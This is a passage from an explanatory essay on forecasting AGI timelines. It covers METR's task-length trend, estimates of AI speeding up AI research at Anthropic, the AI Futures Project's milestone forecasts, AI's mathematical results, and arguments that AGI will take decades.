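The larger uncertainty is about the shape of the curve. In its original paper, METR found that an exponential trend fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The choice is less clear with later data. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

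A change in the assumptions too small to detect in today's few noisy measurements can produce such a disagreement. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a work-year in about 16 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the horizon takes about 26 months to get there. After 36 months, the horizon in the first case has doubled infinitely many times, while in the second it has reached about three work-years.

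A forecaster therefore needs a reason from outside the data to expect the curve to bend. It could bend upward if AI speeds up its own development, which the AI Futures Project tries to model, or downward if growth in computing power slows.

Human working time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises more or less as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

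Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their finding doesn't undermine the recent trend, because leading models had left the flat stretch by early 2025, when their horizons were close to an hour. If anything, the later acceleration is more impressive because the older doublings were partly the easy kind. But the finding does show that a tenfold increase can be easier in one part of the scale than in another. METR has timed people on only a few of the longest tasks in this suite, so nobody has good data on how hard it will be to get from 40 to 2,000 hours.

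Cotra gives a reason to think it could be easy. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project can be split, and a project that takes years of work nearly always should be. Very long tasks may therefore be made up of tasks that each take a few weeks. In the extreme case, AI agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, the curve would have a second flat stretch at the top.

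Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that workers can do without seeing the whole might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team needs, since this removes the work that can be divided.

Completing tasks "consistently" also means succeeding more than 50% of the time. On the invented curve from earlier, a model that completes 80-hour tasks 80% of the time has a 50% horizon of 320 hours. Reaching that from 40 hours takes three doublings, or 11 months at the current pace. Completing 80-hour tasks 99% of the time requires a 50% horizon of nearly 8,000 hours, which would take more than two years to reach.

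### The gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear goals, need little background knowledge and come with automatic scoring. METR checks each task for sixteen kinds of messiness and finds about three on average. When METR had people judge the overall quality of AI work instead of relying on automatic tests, the models did substantially worse.

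Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models' time horizons are far shorter on real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's published data on how their models perform on internal company tasks with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. For the best models as of September 1, 2026, the index-based estimate is an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same models reduces the gap to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

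Critics replied that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the others, and that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If 19% of the tasks that employees assign were impossible, a model would have to complete nearly 99% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On the invented curve, this would make its 80% horizon about 20 times shorter, even though its ability was the same. Its 50% horizon would be only 1.6 times shorter, so a comparison at 50% would be much more informative.

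Even if the 33-fold gap is real, it amounts to five doublings, so the real-work horizon would lag by only 18 months if both horizons grew at the current pace. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain the slower growth, because it would shorten the horizon by the same factor at every measurement. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but if the difference lasts, extrapolations from METR's chart will be too early, and the error will grow each year.

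OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees is consistent with that.

### Which horizon would amount to AGI

No time horizon corresponds to AGI under any of the definitions in use. The Automated Coder comes closest because it also concerns software, and a model that could do a work-year of programming unaided would probably qualify. Sarma and colleagues think people with long timelines should revisit their assumptions sooner, once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. A 50% horizon of one week is not far below that.

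Defining AGI to require breadth can make the forecast date later. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the horizon for some necessary skill is a thousand times shorter than for software and grows at the same rate. It would need ten doublings to reach software's current level, which would take three years at 3.6 months each and almost six at seven months. It would reach a work-year in 2031 at the faster rate and in 2035 at the slower one, compared with 2028 and 2029 for software. The same trend can therefore support a date close to Kokotajlo's or Karpathy's, depending on the doubling time and how much breadth AGI requires.

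The assumption that every skill improves at the same pace is the weakest part of that calculation. No one has measured a doubling time for work that depends on judgment, and Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster who uses the time-horizon chart to predict a date for minimal AGI, or for anything more demanding, therefore has to guess the doubling time for this work.

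## Estimate how much AI speeds up AI research

METR's task-length trend would bend upward if AI sped up AI research, and forecasters with the shortest timelines assume that it will. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI speeds up research, and the faster research makes AI more capable still. Even an AI good only at AI research would therefore bring forward every later capability. In the *AI 2027* scenario, this loop takes the leading company from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

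Progress may not keep accelerating, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose each doubling of AI's efficiency takes 30% more work than the one before. If each doubling lets researchers work 50% faster, the next one takes 13% less time and progress accelerates. If it lets them work only 20% faster, the next one takes 8% more time and progress slows. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), some economic models predict that automated research would compress many years of progress into months, but significant disagreement remains.

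### From computing power to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project simulates this loop to put dates on its milestones. Its model follows "effective compute", which is the computing power that goes into training an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Each simulated future repeats the same steps:

1. AI agents add to the coding that human engineers can do, and they add more as effective compute grows. When agents can do the full range of coding tasks alone, the simulation has reached the Automated Coder (AC).
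2. Coding labor and computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run.
3. "Research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and interpreting them, determines how much the company learns from each. Once AI also has the taste of the best human team, it is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).
4. The results make algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute, and the cycle starts again. It continues through TED-AI to superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

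In August 2026 the group began accounting for the time it takes to train a new model before an improvement has any effect. This makes very fast progress after AC less likely.

The dates of the later milestones depend heavily on when AC arrives, which the group estimates in three ways. The oldest method extrapolates METR's time horizon to the length that would amount to AC. Nobody knows what that length is, or whether any length would be enough. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his guess for the 80% horizon required for AC from three years of work to one. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his AC forecast about six months earlier.

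Another method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster can estimate what a company with an AC would earn and calculate when the trend will reach that amount. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on factors such as how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

The group's favorite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group concedes that its members may have favored inputs that confirmed their views.

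### The uplift calculation

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version of the uplift method that needs only three numbers: the current uplift, the uplift at AC, and the time in which (uplift − 1) doubles. They subtract one because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. The formula is

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (current uplift − 1)].

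In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20x at AC. Growing (uplift − 1) from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table shows the date for other inputs, keeping the uplift at AC at 20x.

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
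|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

The uplift at AC has a fairly small effect on when AC arrives. Using 32x, the full model's value in the median case, would delay AC by only three and a half months. The current uplift matters a lot if it is low. The difference between 1.04x and 1.2x, which an engineer would hardly notice, moves AC by a year because (uplift − 1) is five times larger at 1.2x.

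### Where the inputs come from

The low figures of 1.04x and 1.2x come from a METR study published in February 2026. METR thinks they are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The figures were also six months old by the August forecast. If (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, 1.2x in February would have become about 1.5x by August.

The 4x is the geometric mean of the answers in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. Answers seven months earlier had averaged 1.25x. On those figures, (uplift − 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the later survey followed the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Lifland and his co-authors corrected for this by treating the model as if it had come out when the trend would have reached its score, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo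 uses five months, partly in deference to colleagues who think uplift is growing more slowly.

Staff surveys probably overstate uplift. METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey at Anthropic for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to evidence that people answer such questions badly. Speed is also a poor guide to value. In another survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

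A constant exaggeration would have a limited effect on the forecast. If Anthropic's staff always report three times the true gain above 1x, a reported 4x is really 2x, but the doubling time is still 3.5 months. AC would arrive 5.5 months later than the survey implies. A growing exaggeration, for instance because each new model caused more excitement than the last, would be worse because it would make the estimated growth rate too high.

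METR's respondents give a slower trend. They put the value AI added to their work at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Starting from a current uplift of 2x, that rate would put AC in early 2029. The respondents expected only 2.5x by March 2027, which would be a further slowdown.

Code output can be measured without asking for anyone's opinion, but it is an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but notes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) calculated the effect on research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the extra code is as good as the old, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8 to the power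 0.5, or 2.8x. If some of the extra code is padding and the true increase is fourfold, the formula gives 2x.

With inputs this uncertain, the three forecasters' dates for AC in August 2026 differed widely:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
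| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is half a year earlier than the simple calculation gives. In the full model, uplift grows faster as AI takes over more of the work, and he also took the other methods into account. Lifland allowed more time for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Both medians had already moved a long way since the start of 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

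### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In August, the evidence was all about how fast people seemed to be working. Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the models themselves were improving. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Most of the team judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

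The best public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports this as a 1.9-fold increase, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give increases from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and most fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is.

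The scores could instead reflect a single jump. In spring 2026, Todd considered it more likely that Mythos was a much larger model than that Anthropic's researchers had become three times as fast (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). The released models alone are still consistent with that explanation, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the later, unreleased models make it hard to sustain. Part of the increase may still have been a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted the same scores with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate. dprkay suspects that the rate has only recently reached 2x and was nearer 1.5x for much of the year.

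AI's share of the acceleration is harder to estimate. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make them harder to verify. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

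There are still reasons to take the estimate seriously. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic also does not seem to have exaggerated. In August it told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, while its private central estimate was just below two. The company's safety policy sets a warning threshold at roughly a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed that threshold already.

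The published scores therefore support some acceleration fairly well, a factor of two less well, and the 80% very little.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a company that improves its models twice as fast must be speeding up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

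Models improve because companies use more computing power and find better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, any speedup in overall progress has to come from algorithms. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, since half of one plus half of three is two. If they accounted for two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times.

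Better algorithms in turn come from labor and experiments, which need computing power. If labor and computing power matter equally, speeding up labor tenfold speeds up research only by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. So labor must speed up four- to ninefold to find better algorithms two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold, because months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. Tenfold here means that each researcher works ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve much less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

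The estimate is close to that of Anthropic's staff, who said in informal Slack emoji polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treats this as very loose evidence. The 12x figure is compatible with METR's estimate of 2x because, under Cotra's assumptions, a 12x speedup in labor makes algorithms improve 3.5 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6.

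A labor uplift of this size would have surprised most observers a few months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, considered even a 4x uplift very unlikely and said that accepting that figure would mean forecasting AGI much sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

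### Whether computing power will hold it back

The need for experiments is the main reason to doubt that the acceleration will continue. AI may cut the time it takes to set up an experiment from two days to an afternoon, but the experiment can still wait weeks for the company's chips. If labor can't replace computing power at all, speeding up researchers further would only lengthen the queue.

People who expect rapid acceleration reply that better researchers learn more from each experiment, because they can find bugs before a costly run, test ideas at a smaller scale and drop unpromising ones early. METR's estimate also measures how fast models improved with any delays from limited computing power included, so a shortage has not prevented a doubling. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic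 redacted that analysis too.

The next increase will be harder to get than the last, though. If algorithms account for half of progress and labor for half of algorithmic research, a 10x labor uplift gives an overall speed-up of 2.1x, and a 100x uplift gives 5.5x. AI labor also uses computing power. dprkay notes that heavy users among OpenAI's researchers doubled their spending on AI in about five weeks of summer 2026, to $7,500 a day. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, only a few more doublings are affordable.

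Cotra finds that extrapolating the recent acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, labor uplift would have to grow fast enough to more than offset both the shortage of experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. One year of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether it will.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) first isolate the part of the acceleration that is due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI has multiplied the pace by 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74, which they round to 1.7. Everything else has multiplied it by 2 to the power 0.2, or 1.15, and the product of the two factors is 2. The same calculation turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into a range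 of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's contribution.

The forecasters were surprised, because less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced the model, forecast AC three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate suggests that this assumption was wrong.

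All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, with medians from May to November. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland had not expected even AC until 2030.

They dated SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |
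| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in the uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

These results are not independent, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic and several depend on METR's estimate. If Anthropic is a special case, or if METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early.

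The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. To get it, the forecasters discarded nearly all of the model's simulated futures and kept the few that matched the 1.7x speed-up. The model gave such an outcome less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong in other ways too, and the forecasters say they haven't been able to work out why it failed. The model may also have been right, and the 1.7x too high. When the forecasters also require a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, which they think is about right, the date becomes later.

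The straight-line extension of research taste is more informative because it doesn't assume any further acceleration. If the recent pace continues, SAR still arrives in the second half of 2027. To reject this result, someone who doubts the feedback loop would still have to argue that the recent pace won't last or that research taste will improve more slowly than benchmark scores.

### Whether research taste will keep up

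The argument about taste is the stronger of the two. AECI mostly combines tests with clear goals and checkable answers, but a SAR has to decide which questions are worth asking. Kinniment and colleagues found models much weaker at this kind of work.

Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, are more favorable to the forecasters, with Claude Opus 5 performing on par with human experts. But those tasks also have verifiable answers, so they may not test the judgment that models lack. In the typical simulation behind the February 2027 date, AI already had the research taste of a median AI researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with models' failure to design a useful evaluation in METR's tests.

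The forecasters estimate that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. If AI's research taste stays near the median for some years, companies could have an Automated Coder in 2027 and still need people to choose what it works on. Research would go faster than it does now, but relying on people for those choices would limit its speed, and SAR could come years after the Automated Coder.

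METR's estimate mostly describes AI helping people who still choose the experiments, although staff reported early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training. A doubling under those conditions is good evidence that AI helps researchers a great deal, but much weaker evidence that it could replace the best of them within a year.

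## Weigh the reasons for expecting AGI to take decades

Some arguments for long timelines are about how hard AGI will be to build, and others are about how slowly people will adopt it. Slow adoption can't delay Competent AGI or minimal AGI, because a system can meet either definition without being used. But it could delay large effects on jobs and economic growth by decades.

Ege Erdil, one of the best-known defenders of long timelines, now has a much shorter forecast. When he debated Kokotajlo and Cotra in 2023, his median for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, or about 2063. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, and his median for full automation is 2040, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Full automation is presumably harder than 99% of remote jobs, so his timeline has shortened by more than 20 years. At 14 years away, his forecast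 no longer counts as a long timeline, although the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050 still does.

### Abilities that models lack

New employees become valuable by learning from feedback and their own mistakes, which AI models barely do. A model's internal settings stay fixed after training, and whatever it works out during one task is lost before the next unless someone saves it as notes. In June 2025 Patel called this lack of "continual learning" a huge bottleneck and gave it as his reason for not expecting AGI soon. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast. They were passable at small tasks such as choosing clips, but he couldn't coach them to get better.

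Six months later, Patel (2025) added an argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* based on what AI companies were buying. An industry had grown up to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this spending made little sense if a system that learned as people do was close, since such a system would pick up Excel at work. The inference isn't very strong, because a company that expected a human-like learner in three years could still make money from Excel skills in the meantime.

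Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a more theoretical version of this argument. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it knows. If he is right, no amount of training in advance will be enough. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. But he also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable". He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. So one can agree with Sutton that language models lack something essential and still expect AGI fairly soon. Karpathy, too, called the remaining problems tractable when he gave his estimate of ten years.

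Models also have trouble with perception and movement. In 1988 the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make a computer play checkers like an expert than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts his explanation in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*: evolution spent far longer on grasping and moving around than on abstract reasoning, so these older skills take more computation to reproduce. On this view, people overrate AI's progress in mathematics because they find mathematics hard themselves, and most of the work may still lie ahead. LeCun has related doubts about language models because he thinks text alone can't teach a system how the physical world behaves.

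Clumsy robots delay AGI only if the definition includes physical work. The Levels of AGI and LEAP's question cover only cognitive work, but Karpathy's definition covers every economically valuable task, and the stricter version of HLMI also includes physical work. Early progress on physical skills may still be quick. Erdil told Patel he expects that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, and will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store.

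The usual reply to these arguments is that AI will soon develop the missing abilities itself, and Patel now accepts it. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He thinks AI still lacks the missing abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he expects AI to take over AI research and then make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

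Those two models came out a little over six years apart, so Patel is counting on progress about six times as fast as the average since 2020. METR estimated a factor of two for Anthropic, measured against a different period. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that faster work will be enough. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that models will be superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, which will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect this to change the nature of the models much. If continual learning needs a new idea, and not just many well-run experiments, faster engineering may not bring it much closer.

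### What AI's success in mathematics implies

AI's inability to produce new research results used to be a reasonable argument for expecting AGI to take decades. Two years ago, Patel asked Amodei why models with so much knowledge of so many fields hadn't combined any of it into a discovery. Then OpenAI's models settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and produced 706 further results in October. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how often prime numbers occur (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

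This refutes both the old argument and the fallback that AI only solves famous problems that turn out to be easy. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign. Alpöge did contribute. By his account, he steered the work toward a setting where an idea from a simpler problem might apply, and Claude then got far ahead of him.

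Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the work. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software verify every logical step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. The pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026) explains in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that Lean also helps a model find a proof. The model can attempt a small intermediate result, find out at once whether it holds, and build only on results that pass.

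Suppose a project needs 1,000 steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. Without a checker, the chance that every step is correct is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37%. With a perfect checker, a model that gets each step right only one time in ten can retry every failure and finish after about 10,000 attempts. Most jobs have no checker like Lean, so mistakes go unnoticed and later steps build on them.

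Five days after the Riemann announcement, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page theory of quantum gravity developed through extensive work with GPT-6 Astra. The theory remains unverified and physicists dispute it, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). A theory of nature has to be consistent and also match nature, and no proof checker can test whether it matches. Neuroskeptic notes that a missing proof almost never holds up research in biology.

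The proof also gives little evidence that AI can choose problems, since Bernhard Riemann posed this one. Patel quotes Ord's view that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. The proof didn't immediately bring understanding, either. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) recounts the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". That may change soon, because Luke Sernau and collaborators have already produced a version less than 0.5% of the length.

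Timelines depend a lot on whether AI research is more like mathematics or biology. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Patel agrees. He argues that mathematicians want to understand things, but AI companies mainly want a recipe that trains better models, and they can test whether a recipe works. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier because its central mechanism was already familiar. A persistent AI that connected ideas from neighboring fields might have found it sooner.

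Some historical evidence supports the opposite view. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Newton and Leibniz both arrived at calculus. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions such cases as a reason to doubt that raw thinking power drives discovery. If several people find an idea once the conditions are right, adding more geniuses may not bring it forward by much. The transformer is consistent with this, since even on Douglas's account it would have arrived only two years sooner.

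Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, objected that before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that captures the right ability and that the AI can't game. Wu considers this most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. But these tests are much slower and more expensive than checking a proof in Lean, because finding out whether a training recipe works can take weeks and many chips. They also don't measure whether an AI chose a question worth asking, and METR found models weak at that sort of judgment. AI research therefore seems to lie somewhere between mathematics and biology in how easily results can be checked.

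The evidence on everyday work is thinner. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it are rather odd, and include simulated vending-machine businesses, a "village" of AI agents that organizes live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with such complex tasks. Williams thinks AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still have trouble planning a wedding.

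The mathematical results should shorten a forecast for the Automated Coder more than one for minimal AGI, because software has tests that a computer can run. Minimal AGI must be competent at everything people typically do, including tasks with no answer key.

### The last tasks

Companies tend to automate the easiest parts of a job first, which leaves the hardest for last. So if AI goes from doing half of a job's tasks to doing 90% in three years, the rest could still take more than one more year. Erdil used this argument to support multi-decade timelines. Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, describes a similar pattern as a "march of nines". Getting from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as getting to 90%, and getting to 99.9% takes as much again.

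How long this takes depends on whether progress continues at the same pace. If AI can do 90% of the tasks in an occupation, and the share it can't do halves in the next year, it will then be able to do 95%.

| | After two years | Reaches 99% | Reaches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every halving takes a year | 97.5% | After 3.3 years | After 6.6 years |
| Each halving takes 50% longer than the last | 97% | After 6 years | After 28 years |

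After two years the two paths differ by half a percentage point, too small a gap to measure reliably, yet one finishes in the early 2030s and the other in the 2050s. Rapid progress on the first 90% is compatible with both.

The remaining tasks may not be automated one by one, though. Suppose accountants, paralegals and customer-service agents all still have work because AI can't remember what happened last month. One advance in memory could then automate large parts of all three jobs at once. The argument about missing abilities and the argument about last tasks therefore overlap, so their delays shouldn't simply be added together. If a few missing abilities account for most of the difficult tasks, the remaining work won't take long to automate once AI has those abilities.

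LEAP's threshold for AGI requires AI to do only 90% of the tasks in each occupation, so the last tenth of a job can't delay AGI under that definition, but a few occupations where AI falls short of 90% can.

AI has improved at programming faster than Erdil expected. He and Kokotajlo once worked out a possible bet on when AI could largely replace the engineers that Kokotajlo, who doesn't code, would need to build his machine-learning experiments. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, while Erdil thought it would probably take more than 15. Models now finish week-long software tasks about half the time, so Kokotajlo's forecast looks much closer. But programming has plentiful automatic tests, so the last programming tasks left to automate may be easier for AI than the last tasks of a manager or a teacher.

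### Limits on computing power

The largest training runs have grown quickly partly because companies keep spending more on them, and that spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that companies could build a $1 trillion computing cluster by about 2030, but that this is probably near the most the US economy could sustain. New chips, data centers and power supplies also take time to build.

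If spending leveled off, only better hardware would add computing power. At the rate Cotra assumed in 2020, with computation per dollar doubling every two and a half years, a tenfold increase would take more than eight years, compared with less than two at the fourfold annual growth of recent training runs. Better algorithms could partly offset the slowdown. If they kept tripling the value of each unit of computing power every year, effective compute would still grow tenfold in 20 months, compared with 11 months if training runs kept growing at their recent rate. But algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test them.

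People with short timelines accept the limit but expect AGI to arrive before it is reached. Epoch AI estimates that by 2030 companies could train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. The increase from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4 was about as large.

A limit of this kind makes late dates more likely without moving the median much. If a forecaster gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 on, provided it hasn't arrived already, the median is 2032 and the upper quartile is 2037. If the annual chance instead falls to 3% after 2030 because computing power grows more slowly, the median moves four years, to 2036, and the upper quartile moves 22 years, to 2059. A forecaster can therefore take the limit very seriously and still have a fairly short timeline.

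Computing power also looks less decisive after 2026, since METR's time horizon grew faster even as growth in chip sales slowed.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who evaluate AI, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because businesses, laws and habits have to change before a new capability is of much use. In high-stakes fields such as medicine, people also have good reason to wait for evidence that a system is safe.

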